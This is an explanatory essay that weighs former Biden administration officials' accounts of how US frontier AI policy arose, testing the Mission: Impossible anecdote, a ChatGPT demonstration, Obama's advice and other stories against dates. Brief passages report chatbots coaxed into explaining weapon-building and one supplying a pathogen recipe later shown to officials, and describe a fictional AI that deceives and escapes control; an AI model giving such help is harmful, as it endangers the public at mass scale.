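# How Biden administration officials have explained US frontier AI policy

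## The policies, the officials and the kinds of account they give

Between 2022 and 2024, President Joe Biden's administration made US policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It restricted chip exports, obtained promises from AI companies, issued an executive order and told the national security agencies how to adopt and secure the technology. Several officials who worked on these policies have since explained in interviews, speeches and anecdotes for reporters how the policies came about. A retrospective account is an official's explanation, given after a decision, of how and why the government made it.

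Officials' accounts are hard to do without. The documents the White House released are public, but only the officials who took part in the discussions can say which arguments persuaded whom. But those officials have reputations to protect, and their memories have had time to change. The simplest way to check their accounts is to compare them with the dates of events.

### The sequence of policies

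- 4 October 2022: Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, set out five protections that Americans should have against harmful automated systems, such as data privacy and access to a human being who can fix a problem. All three worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office.
- 7 October 2022: the Commerce Department announced the chip controls, export restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. The equipment rules took effect that day and the rules on the chips themselves on 21 October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
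- 30 November 2022: the company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. It soon set records for the speed of its growth, as HISTORY.com's editors recount in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).
- 4 May 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped by, according to the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023).
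- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments, a set of safety promises with no legal penalty for breach. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) the administration added that it was already developing an executive order. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, the date of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
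- 30 October 2023: Biden issued the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in which he gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on the safe development and use of AI.
- 24 October 2024: Biden issued the National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive to the defence, intelligence and other security agencies on adopting and securing AI. Its premise, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) puts it, was that advances at the frontier would matter for national security in the near future.
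- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office.

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 of his other orders and memoranda. The AI order appears far down the list, between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and none is specific to AI. He also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind, so the memorandum on AI came under review that day but was not revoked. Neither the chip controls nor the voluntary commitments are on the list of revocations. *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a page from NIST, the federal standards agency, gives the same dates for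 the AI order's issue and revocation.

The chip controls came 54 days before ChatGPT's release, the meeting with the four company heads about five months after it, and the executive order eleven months after it. The Blueprint and the chip controls came out only three days apart, but from different parts of the government with different concerns. OSTP wrote about biased algorithms in housing and health care, and the Commerce Department wrote about Chinese weapons and surveillance, so an official who spoke of "our AI policy" in 2022 could have meant either one.

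### Who the officials were

Bruce Reed was deputy chief of staff for policy and has the best claim of the people discussed here to have run the domestic side of AI policy. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) credits him with leading the government-wide effort behind both the voluntary commitments and the executive order. This is praise from his new employer, but it fits his rank and his presence at the May 2023 meeting. Common Sense Media is a nonprofit organisation concerned with children and technology. Reed advised it from 2015 to 2020, when he was also a lead negotiator of California's 2018 consumer privacy law, so he had been involved in disputes over how technology companies treat their users before he worked on AI. He returned to the organisation in March 2025 to lead its work on AI.

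Reed's superior was Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, who attended the May 2023 meeting and helped convene the second group of companies that September. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer and applied physicist who had also worked as a venture capitalist, directed OSTP and advised the president on science and technology. Alondra Nelson was OSTP's deputy director for science and society and helped lead the year-long process that produced the Blueprint. The White House did not list her among the fourteen participants in the May meeting, and her testimony mostly concerns the work of 2022.

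Jake Sullivan, national security adviser for the whole of Biden's term, was the senior figure on the national security side. Harvard Kennedy School appointed him to a professorship of statecraft from April 2025. He also co-hosts a podcast, *The Long Game* (Harvard Kennedy School, *Jake Sullivan*), so he has a regular outlet for his views on foreign policy.

Ben Buchanan has given some of the most detailed accounts. He worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, first as a director for technology and national security on Sullivan's National Security Council staff and later as special adviser for AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* describes him as responsible for coordinating the administration's actions on AI. He now teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS).

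Sources disagree about when Buchanan became special adviser on AI. Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* has him in the post from 2021, while Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) gives June 2023. The later date is almost certainly right, because Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, introduced him in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) as having held the National Security Council post first. Buchanan was therefore on the security staff when the chip controls were made, and he took up the AI post after the meeting with the company heads and only weeks before the voluntary commitments. He witnessed the work on the chip controls from the start, but some of his account of the commitments may come from colleagues.

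The former officials' current jobs also matter when weighing their accounts. Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to the Biden approach, looked at what 35 former staff members were doing and found most of the leading ones at universities and think tanks, with some in the AI industry. It describes them as waiting to write national policy again and arguing in the meantime that they had been right. They do have an incentive to defend their record, because a professor of statecraft or the head of an AI programme at a nonprofit relies partly on government experience for professional standing. That incentive does not show that their accounts are wrong, and their critics also have an interest in defending their own version of events. Pirate Wires complains that safety always came first and that policy to secure the American lead took a long time to arrive. The chip controls do not fit that complaint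 very well, since the Biden administration announced them nine months before any company promised it a safety test.

### When they were speaking

An official can describe the same policy while promoting it in office, while preparing to leave, and after a successor has undone part of it. What the official knows and is free to say changes between these moments.

The first large batch of tasks under Executive Order 14110 fell due on 28 January 2024, after 90 days. Soon afterwards, Buchanan told an interviewer in The Cipher Brief's *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation* that the government had met "a hundred percent" of its deliverables on schedule. The claim is useful because outsiders could check it, and Buchanan pointed to a public tracker of the tasks. But the administration had written the tasks and set the deadlines itself, and an agency can deliver a document on time without making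 any AI system safer. A serving official also has little reason to volunteer which tasks were easy or which departments resisted. However, he cannot adjust his account to fit the outcome, because he does not know it yet. A statement from this period is therefore better evidence of what officials intended than a better-informed one made later.

After Trump won the 2024 election, the officials' talks turned to the administration's record. Prabhakar gave her last public talk in office on 14 January 2025, at George Washington University. According to GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025), she listed steps the administration had taken to manage AI's risks: banks had to explain why an algorithm turned down a loan, health care providers had to make sure that diagnostic systems did not discriminate, and a new federal rule barred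 the use of AI to impersonate a business or agency. Buchanan had spoken at CSIS five weeks earlier. CSIS's summary of the event, in *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance with Ben Buchanan*, lists the administration's biggest achievements as the AI Bill of Rights, the AI Safety Institute (a testing and standards body at the Commerce Department), the Hiroshima process (a G7 effort to agree on principles for AI) and the National Security Memorandum on AI.

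The two lists have no items in common. Both are brief and second-hand, so they are limited evidence, but they illustrate a problem with farewell remarks. Officials choose which achievements to mention based on their audience and their own area of responsibility. A list of achievements is a poor guide to why the government acted, and an even poorer guide to what it did not act on.

Buchanan spoke again in late 2025, this time as a professor, on ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said he had arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses about AI and national security that he "couldn't prove to anyone" but that had since come true. He said he was proud that the administration had taken some of its biggest actions "before the whole world woke up". By the time of the interview, AI's importance was widely recognised, and his host, Jordan Schneider, mentioned that Nvidia, the leading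 designer of AI chips, was worth $5 trillion. Buchanan said he would have wanted to go faster, "especially given what I now know about how correct the general theory was".

Hindsight made it easy in late 2025 to feel that the importance of computing power had been plain in 2021, but Buchanan has evidence from before then. He says he used a *Foreign Affairs* article in the summer of 2020 to urge the United States to think less about data and more about computing power. The article is good evidence of what he believed at the time, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed or what any of them thought about dangers from the models themselves. Buchanan was also freer to express regrets after leaving office. He told Schneider that the 2022 chip controls should have used a different technical threshold and that restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, should have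 come sooner. Accounts that officials give after leaving office tend to be franker than those they give in office, but also more open to hindsight.

### Justification, excuse and hindsight bias

Much of what the officials have to explain is delay. People can justify a delay or excuse it, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a man puts off mending his roof and a storm brings it down. He might tell his family that the roofer had advised him to wait for dry weather, because work on wet timber does more harm than good. That would be a justification, because he is claiming that waiting was right. Or he might say that he should have had the work done in the spring, but he was in hospital. That would be an excuse, because he admits he was at fault but gives a reason to blame him less.

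The justification and the excuse have to be checked differently. To check the justification, someone would need to find out whether the roofer's advice was sound and whether he gave it before the storm. To check the excuse, they would need to find out whether the man really was in hospital and whether he could have phoned a roofer from his bed. Feeling sorry for the man does not turn a bad justification into a good excuse.

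Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember a past expectation as clearer or more certain than it was. A neighbour who says she always knew the roof would collapse, although she parked her car under it all winter, may not be lying. But where she parked is better evidence of what she expected than her memory is. For an official, the equivalent evidence is whatever he or she wrote, signed or spent money on before the outcome was known.

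An official's account can mix justification with excuse. When Buchanan explained to ChinaTalk why the chip controls took until October 2022, he justified the delay by saying that a government should not lightly cut a country of China's size off from an important technology, and that it was fair to have "a gauntlet to run" first. He also recalled that the world was preoccupied with COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine and that few people cared about AI, which comes nearer to an excuse. Both explanations may be true, but they need separate evidence, and only the justification implies that a government with more time and attention should have moved just as slowly. Buchanan does not always read later knowledge back into his earlier motives. Asked about his first interest in AI, around 2014 and 2015, he said he would love to claim that he knew where it was heading but had in truth simply found it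 intriguing.

### The four claims

Reed, Buchanan and their colleagues make four kinds of claim in their accounts. One is that a particular experience or argument turned Biden and his staff towards AI in 2023. The timeline is an important check on this kind of claim, because nothing can have caused a policy that was already under way. An influence that came early enough may still have been one among many.

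Another account is that the administration acted early. That claim can't be tested without specifying what it acted before. Acting before the public took an interest is a lower standard than acting before the danger arose, and a government can meet it on chips without meeting it on the safety of AI models.

Officials also claim that where they did wait, the delay was reasonable. Whether they are offering a justification or an excuse matters most for this claim, especially when it concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of mass harm from AI through, for example, biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The claim is consistent with their claim to have acted early only if the two concern different policies or dangers.

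The remaining claim is that the administration's work lasts. Executive Order 14110 was revoked on 20 January 2025, so an official who makes this claim has to say what survived it, whether a rule, an institution, or a habit that companies and agencies kept up without the order.

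## The Mission: Impossible anecdote and what it can explain

The best-known story about how Biden came to worry about AI involves a Mission: Impossible film. It comes from an interview Reed gave to the Associated Press, and within two days several outlets were presenting it as the reason for the executive order. Reed had not said that, and the dates are strong evidence against it.

### What the Associated Press published

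On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* during a weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat. "If he hadn't already been concerned" about the dangers of AI, Reed, who watched it with him, told the AP, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

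The film's villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. It then escapes onto the internet, where it can break into any communication device and impersonate anyone. Governments compete to control it, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI risk, observes in *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways* that almost nobody but the hero wants to destroy it.

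Boak and O'Brien mentioned the film only after several paragraphs on how Biden had learned about AI. His science advisory council had discussed it at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. He had questioned technology executives and civil society groups, and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist had talked to him about using AI to explain the origins of the universe. The reporters introduced the screening by calling AI "seemingly inescapable" for Biden, so they were presenting it as an example of AI coming up even in his time off. They did not say which weekend the screening took place.

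The words "already" and "more" in Reed's sentence only make sense if Biden was worried before the film began. If a woman who gave up driving last year saw a report of a motorway crash, her brother might remark that if she hadn't already been nervous about cars, she now had plenty more to be nervous about. Nobody would conclude from his remark that the crash had made her give up driving.

The sentence also does not mention the executive order, and Reed does not quote anything Biden said about the film or describe anything he did because of it. "He saw plenty more to worry about" might describe the president's reaction or be little more than a wry comment on the plot.

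### How the story grew

The strongest versions of the anecdote appeared almost immediately. On 31 October, ComicBook's *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* (2023) said that Biden "was inspired to issue such an order" after watching the film. On the same day, Last Movie Outpost's *MISSION: IMPOSSIBLE Scared Biden Over A.I.* attributed the order to the film "and fake news".

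*Fortune* followed on 1 November with *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, in which Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Military.com's *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) described his latest push on AI as "in part inspired by" the screening. The A.V. Club made the boldest claim in its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*. The headline writer changed Reed's "already" to "started".

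Some of these articles include details that weaken their own headlines. Hagy and Jones wrote that the order was "months in the making" and that it was unclear when Biden had seen the film. *Fortune* had carried the AP's full report two days earlier. The A.V. Club conceded that the film was not the only thing that persuaded Biden. The entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot, in *Mission: Impossible Is Shaping White House Policy Towards AI*, called the film "just the icing on the cake" after months of meetings with scientists.

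Some outlets also made mistakes about the source. An article carried by the newsletter AIPressRoom, *Biden Apparently Got Scared of AI After Watching the New “Mission: Impossible”*, credited Reed's remarks to a "PBS interview", but PBS had only republished an updated version of the AP's report, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, under the AP reporters' names. The A.V. Club wrongly called Reed the chief of staff, which was Zients's job. Last Movie Outpost attributed the word "terrifying", which Reed had used to describe voice cloning, to the president. Gizmodo's *Watching Mission: Impossible Got Joe Biden to Be ‘Alarmed’ About AI* cited *Variety* and *Time*, so its readers got the story third-hand.

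In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who teaches a course partly about popular culture and policymaking, judged the film's part in the order "modest at best" on the AP's own evidence. He looked at six of that week's later stories and found that none had any information about the order beyond the AP's. A reader who saw the claim in all six therefore had no more reason to believe it than a reader who saw it once.

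Drezner is a little hard on some of the headline writers when he says that all six headlines suggest the film inspired the order. In its headline, Deadline reported only that Biden's concern "grew" after the film, which is a fair reading of Reed. Kilander (2023) was similarly restrained in *The Independent*, writing in *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night* that the film had "boosted" the president's concerns and also describing the official meetings. Coverage became misleading when writers went from saying the film had added to Biden's worries to saying it had led him to sign the order.

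### Testing the claim by dates

*Dead Reckoning Part One* opened on 12 July 2023, ten weeks after Biden dropped in on the May meeting with the company heads. In June he met AI experts and civil society advocates in San Francisco and told the advocates to take as long as they needed. Reed was working on AI strategy even before the May meeting. A magazine profile, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, describes him in his West Wing office that spring, already in charge of developing the administration's strategy and wondering whether the public was worried enough.

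The White House announced the voluntary commitments on 21 July, nine days after the film opened. An official had briefed reporters on them the day before, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. In its fact sheet, the White House reported that it had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments. The administration probably could not have conceived them, negotiated them with seven companies and consulted twenty governments in a little over a week.

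The same fact sheet shows that the White House was already developing the executive order by then, which makes it very unlikely that the film prompted it. But the fact sheet doesn't give the day drafting began, so it can't rule the film out on its own. Biden could have watched it on its first weekend, 15 and 16 July, and asked for an order on the Monday, and the White House could have announced the work on the Friday.

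The AP report makes that possibility unlikely. According to Boak and O'Brien, months of meetings led up to the drafting, so if staff were drafting by 21 July, the process began well before the film opened on 12 July. The studio might have sent the White House an advance copy, but none of these outlets reports one, and it would have had to arrive months early to make a difference.

The date of the screening is unknown, and it still matters for smaller claims. Fifteen weekends passed between the film's opening and Thursday 26 October, when Biden and his aides reviewed the final text. If he saw it in July, he had three months to press his staff about something it had brought to mind, but by mid-October there was little left to change except his speech. *Fortune* wrote that he had watched it "recently", but Hagy and Jones admitted in the same article that they did not know when.

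Even an exact date for the screening would show only that the film could have influenced the order. A provision added to the draft after the screening, or a note from Biden asking for one, would be better evidence, but nobody has produced either. The AP does trace one of the president's priorities, the labelling of AI-generated content, to the fake images and sounds his staff had shown him. The order's requirement that leading developers share safety test results had a precursor in the promise companies made on 21 July to test their systems before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

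### What the story could mean

People who repeat the anecdote can mean different things by it. They might mean that Biden would not have taken up AI or issued the order without the film. The dates rule this out for his interest in AI and nearly rule it out for the order. Reed's own sentence is also inconsistent with this claim, which has no other witness.

A more modest claim is that the order was coming anyway, but the film made Biden push harder for it after that weekend. This is possible, and there is plenty of evidence that he wanted speed. Zients told the AP that Biden had said, "We can't move at a normal government pace." But neither Zients nor the AP connected that instruction with the film, and in the PBS version Boak and O'Brien place it when the staff were formulating the order. The White House took 101 days from announcing that it was drafting an order to signing it. Without the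 date of the screening, nobody can say whether the work sped up afterwards.

The film may instead have given Biden a vivid picture of a risk he already knew about. This fits Reed's words best, since a submarine crew dying because its own systems deceived it is more vivid than a briefing paper on loss of control. But Reed did not say which risk he meant. Mowshowitz inferred that the film had made Biden "far more worried about AI alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The Entity also imitates people's voices, though, and Biden already knew the dangers of voice cloning from demonstrations, so the film could have made him more worried about telephone fraud without changing how much he worried about rogue AI.

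Finally, the anecdote may be colour for a press story. It certainly made a long article about a long document easier to read. Drezner points out that Reed was willing to tell it on the record and that readers know much more about *Mission: Impossible* films than about artificial intelligence. He also suspects the film made a bigger impression on Reed than on Biden, though he is guessing from the tone of two quotations.

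The evidence therefore supports the view that officials told the anecdote to add colour. It is plausible that the film also gave Biden a vivid picture of AI's dangers, but it is unclear whether it added urgency. A story told for colour can still be true, so the anecdote's press value is no reason to doubt that the screening took place or that Biden was struck by it.

### The critics' use of it, and the case for telling it

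Opponents of the order used the anecdote to criticize it. The Western Journal's *Is Biden's Monday Executive Order Influenced by Something He Saw in Newest 'Mission Impossible' Movie?* said on the day of the signing that Biden was "absolutely influenced by the film" and seemed to be letting action films "dictate real-world policy". It also said that Reed brought up the submarine scene, but in the AP report the description of that scene is the reporters' own.

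A week later, HotAir's *The President is Learning About AI From Movies* (2023) recalled President Reagan's 1985 joke that a *Rambo* film had taught him how to handle the next hostage crisis. Directly under the headline, it reprinted the AP's sentences about the science council, the Cabinet and the months of meetings. Taylor Millard of InsideSources called the order perhaps the only one "ever inspired by Tom Cruise" and wrote that the film had "reportedly left the president shaken", which goes beyond anything Reed told the AP.

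They argue, roughly, that the film caused the order and the AI in the film is a fantasy, so the order is a response to a fantasy. They had some expert support on the second point, since Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, had told *The Washington Post* earlier in 2023 that the Entity was "absurd" as a portrait of real AI. But the film did not cause the order, and the conclusion would not follow even if it had. A president can get interested in a subject for a silly reason and then sign a sensible order about it, or a bad one, so the order has to be judged by reading it.

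Several critics criticised the order without relying on the film. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Millard that the order was a blueprint for "back door computing regulation". In Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that leading AI companies stood to gain from regulation that would hold back their competitors. He does not mention Tom Cruise, and traces Washington's urgency to ChatGPT and to a public statement on the risk of human extinction signed by the heads of leading AI companies. His account is more damaging to the White House than the film anecdote because it implies that interested parties had steered the government.

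There is a reasonable case that Reed was right to tell the story. He was in the room, and he worded his account carefully enough not to mislead anyone who reads the sentence itself. An aide inventing a flattering origin for a major policy would be unlikely to choose an action film, so the embarrassment the story caused is some evidence that the screening happened. Most voters knew nothing about the executive order, which was long and technical, but many could picture a president watching a film in which a computer sinks a submarine.

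However, Reed had spent decades in politics and could have guessed what the headlines would be. The order also dealt with privacy, civil rights and workers' rights, and the film didn't help readers understand those parts.

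## Other accounts of what persuaded the president

Besides the story about the film, Reed has given other accounts of how Biden came to care about AI, and so have other officials. Prabhakar has described showing the president ChatGPT. Aides to Barack Obama have described the former president's advice, and reporters have written about a cabinet member who typed an alarming question into a chatbot. Most of these events probably happened, but it is much harder to say whether any of them influenced Biden.

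### The ChatGPT demonstration

According to Wired, which interviewed Prabhakar in May 2024, the demonstration took place in the Oval Office in March 2023. Quartz's summary of the interview says Biden's first prompt was about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his home state of Delaware. He was thinking about New Jersey because he had just given the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, who comes from there. Biden and Prabhakar asked the chatbot to explain the case to a first grader, and the reply began "OK, kiddo". They then asked for a Supreme Court brief and got what Prabhakar called a "very formal legal analysis". An image generator produced a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, behind the president's desk.

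Prabhakar told much the same story that September in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) and added a song to the list of prompts. She said Biden immediately asked how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were, "and you know, then we were off to the races".

The date of the demonstration is uncertain by only a few weeks. Biden presented Springsteen's medal on 21 March 2023, so the demonstration came after that. In *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), a White House official says that Biden saw a ChatGPT demonstration in April, and also mentions the dog picture. According to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* (2023), officials told reporters on 4 May that Biden had tried the chatbot. Their remark is the best evidence that the demonstration took place,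 because they made it almost six months before there was an executive order to explain.

Prabhakar gave an early account of Biden's reaction in an August 2023 interview with the Associated Press, which Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). She said Biden was "laser-focused" on what AI was and how people were using it, and then went immediately to the consequences. She was already describing an inquisitive president before the order, so she did not invent that description afterwards to fit it. But she was describing several conversations and did not identify one as the turning point.

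The strong claim comes from TIME's writer, Harry Booth, who wrote that the order "might not have happened" without Prabhakar. In Business Insider, Varanasi (2024) also encouraged readers to connect the two events, writing that Biden tried ChatGPT and a few months later signed "sweeping legislation". (An executive order is not legislation.)

Some of the administration's work on AI was under way before the demonstration, although Prabhakar's "off to the races" suggests that the demonstration started something. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was already more than five months old, and in February 2023 Biden had signed an order telling agencies to root out bias in new technologies, including AI, according to press coverage collected by The American Presidency Project. That order dealt with discrimination and had little to do with chatbots, so the demonstration may still have turned Biden's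 attention to them.

Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* that Biden's science advisory council met him privately on 4 April to discuss AI's opportunities and risks. Asked that day whether AI was dangerous, Biden said, "It remains to be seen. Could be," according to Fortune (2023). If Wired's date is right, he had already watched ChatGPT write a legal brief when he gave that noncommittal public answer. If the demonstration took place in April, as an official told ABC News, it may have come afterward.

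A month later he told the heads of the AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The remark appears in a video on his Twitter account, described in an AP report carried by the television station KOIN. His tone may have changed because he became more worried during April, or because he was guarded when answering a question and blunter when making a point to executives.

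### Fake images and cloned voices

Reed emphasised different things, telling Boak and O'Brien in October 2023 that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read some bad AI poetry, and heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of a person's speech into an entire fake conversation. Biden wanted to protect older Americans from scammers who phone them imitating their loved ones' voices.

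Reed and Prabhakar both mention the dog, which suggests that they were partly remembering the same session. The official who spoke to Landers and Barr also mentioned ChatGPT and the dog together, and added that Biden saw deepfake videos of himself. Prabhakar, an engineer, focused on what the chatbot could do with a legal case, while Reed, who had negotiated a privacy law, focused on the fakes. Both accounts may be accurate, but the session they seem to share should count as only one influence on Biden.

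Reed used stronger language after he left office. In Sidecar's podcast interview *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, he said that deepfakes "scared the heck out of" Biden because governments and societies depend on trust. He admitted that most people in the White House had not seen ChatGPT coming, and said that AI scams were clearly happening, but on a smaller scale than he had anticipated. An official who only wanted to make himself look good would have little reason to mention that, so the interview deserves some credence.

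Reed also told Politico Magazine about a meeting in spring 2023 with Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticizing social media companies. Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin were publicly warning about synthetic voices. A newsletter article, *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, quotes their example: the Chinese Communist Party could give every American on TikTok a filter that made them sound like Biden or Trump, and society would break down "into incoherence".

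That is close to the fear about trust that Reed attributes to Biden. But Reed's earlier work on privacy had probably made him receptive before Harris arrived. The meeting is better evidence about Reed than about the president, since anything Harris said there could reach Biden only through Reed.

### Obama's advice

Four days after Biden signed the order, aides to Biden and Obama gave Obama some of the credit. They told NBC that Biden had asked for Obama's help and that Obama had held video meetings with West Wing staff, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*. The aides said Biden had never before turned to Obama on a major policy initiative.

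Biden's and Obama's offices confirmed Obama's involvement to the Washington Examiner (*Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House’s*, 2023). Biden and Obama spoke by telephone in June 2023 and had lunch later that month. At Biden's request, Obama then joined conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan about new AI rules. He also spoke to company leaders, advocates and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. An official in Obama's office said Obama had pressed for attention to false information, discrimination and bias as well as national security.

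Obama had been interested in AI since at least 2016, when his White House published a report on it. The Examiner also reports that he noticed the breakthroughs of 2022 and raised the subject with Biden, who urged him to consult the administration. If that conversation was in 2022, it came before Prabhakar's demonstration. However, the White House official who spoke to Landers and Barr mentioned only the June lunch, and neither article describes anything the White House did as a result of an earlier talk.

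By June, Reed was already developing the strategy and Biden had spoken to the company heads about "enormous danger", so June was late for a turning point. It was still early enough to affect the voluntary commitments of 21 July, and the aides told NBC that Obama had helped lay the groundwork for companies to agree to testing before release.

According to ABC's headline, Obama helped "draft" the order, but the article describes meetings, calls and encouragement, and does not mention him writing any of the text. Zients called his advice "critical", but he had good reason to be generous, because praise from a popular former president was useful to an administration announcing a new policy. Both offices benefited from the story, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals would be.

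### The bioweapon question and the box of test tubes

Biden's cabinet also experimented with ChatGPT. One member asked whether it knew how to make a bioweapon, according to Business Insider's *Biden's cabinet wants to know if ChatGPT can make a bioweapon* (2023), which credited Politico. The question shows that at least one cabinet member had catastrophic risk in mind, but it is weak evidence about what persuaded the president because it does not reveal what anyone else in the room thought.

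Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, gave White House officials a more elaborate demonstration. He brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

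An article carried by the MIT Media Lab describes what appears to be the same box. In 2023 the MIT scientist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. He packed the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks.

Buchanan later told CBS News that the administration had been "very alert to" biological risk and pointed to the long section on biology in the order, AlterNet reported. By then he was an adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies that had made the voluntary commitments. The section itself is better evidence than his later description, because its text has been fixed since the White House published it in October 2023. Prabhakar's interview with the AP that August is also useful evidence. Asked which uses of AI concerned her, she first described a chatbot that people had coaxed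 into explaining how to build a weapon, then mentioned wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, and privacy.

### The accounts side by side

| Event | Who gets the decisive part | Danger in view | Evidence apart from the teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT demonstration, March or April 2023 | Prabhakar | None in particular; Biden asked about uses and risks | Officials said on 4 May 2023 that Biden had tried ChatGPT; an official described a similar session to Landers and Barr |
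| Fake images and voice cloning, by October 2023 | The staff who showed them to Biden | Deception and fraud | The same official mentioned the dog picture and deepfake videos; the order called for guidance on labelling AI content |
| Tristan Harris's meeting with Reed, spring 2023 | Harris, by way of Reed | Fake political voices, judging by Harris's public warnings | Those warnings show what Harris believed, but not what effect he had |
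| Obama's advice, mainly from June 2023 | Obama | False information, bias and national security | Both men's offices confirmed it |
| Cabinet session, 2023 | Nobody | Biological weapons | Boak and O'Brien report that the cabinet discussed AI at two meetings |
| Box of test tubes, 2023 | Casagrande and Esvelt | A man-made pandemic | The order has a long section on biology |

The evidence in the last column mostly shows that these events happened, and much less of it bears on whether they changed anyone's mind. Its two documents, the guidance on labelling and the section on biology, show that the White House acted on a danger, but not who had alerted the White House to it.

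### Contributing and necessary causes

A contributing cause makes an outcome more likely, brings it about sooner or changes some detail of it. A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Suppose a landlord has told a family to leave by June, and in April the neighbour's dog bites their son. The family would have moved without the bite, but it may make them search harder and choose a home with a fence. They may well tell their friends about the dog because it makes a better story than the landlord's letter.

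Of these events, the ChatGPT demonstration is the most likely to have been necessary, because it came early and Prabhakar remembers work following from it. But Biden had other chances to learn what ChatGPT could do. His science council discussed AI with him on 4 April, and the company heads came to the White House a month later. By then the chatbot was famous, and anyone on his staff could have shown it to him. Without Prabhakar's session, he might have taken up AI a few weeks later and less enthusiastically, but it is hard to believe that he would have ignored it until the end of October.

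Biden would probably also have issued the order without the fake images and cloned voices. But if nobody had shown him a fake of himself, the order might have put less emphasis on labelling and said less about watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify content as AI-generated.

The case for Obama is weaker. He joined after the work had begun, and the aides credit him more with the companies' promises than with the order. Tristan Harris met an official who was already in charge of the strategy. The cabinet's bioweapon question might have encouraged a department to take the biology section seriously, but no account links the two. The order is also unlikely to have had a single cause, because so many people contributed to it. It was very long, partly because, as Reed told Sidecar, cabinet members were excited about AI and wanted their own departments to contribute.

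The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is more likely to have been a necessary cause than any of these meetings. Without it, Prabhakar would have had no famous chatbot to demonstrate, and the company heads would probably not have been at the White House in May 2023. Regret over the government's slow response to social media may also have mattered. Neither explanation gives an official a leading role, which may be partly why officials' best stories are about meetings.

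Some meetings are missing from the stories. Boak (2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer and the head of its AI work, hosted a fundraiser for Biden's re-election campaign on 19 June 2023, the day before Biden met AI experts in San Francisco. Biden may not have discussed AI at the fundraiser. But an aide explaining what persuaded the president is more likely to mention a Nobel Prize winner than a donor, so the anecdotes are not a fair sample of the people Biden listened to.

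### Deception, fraud and catastrophic risk

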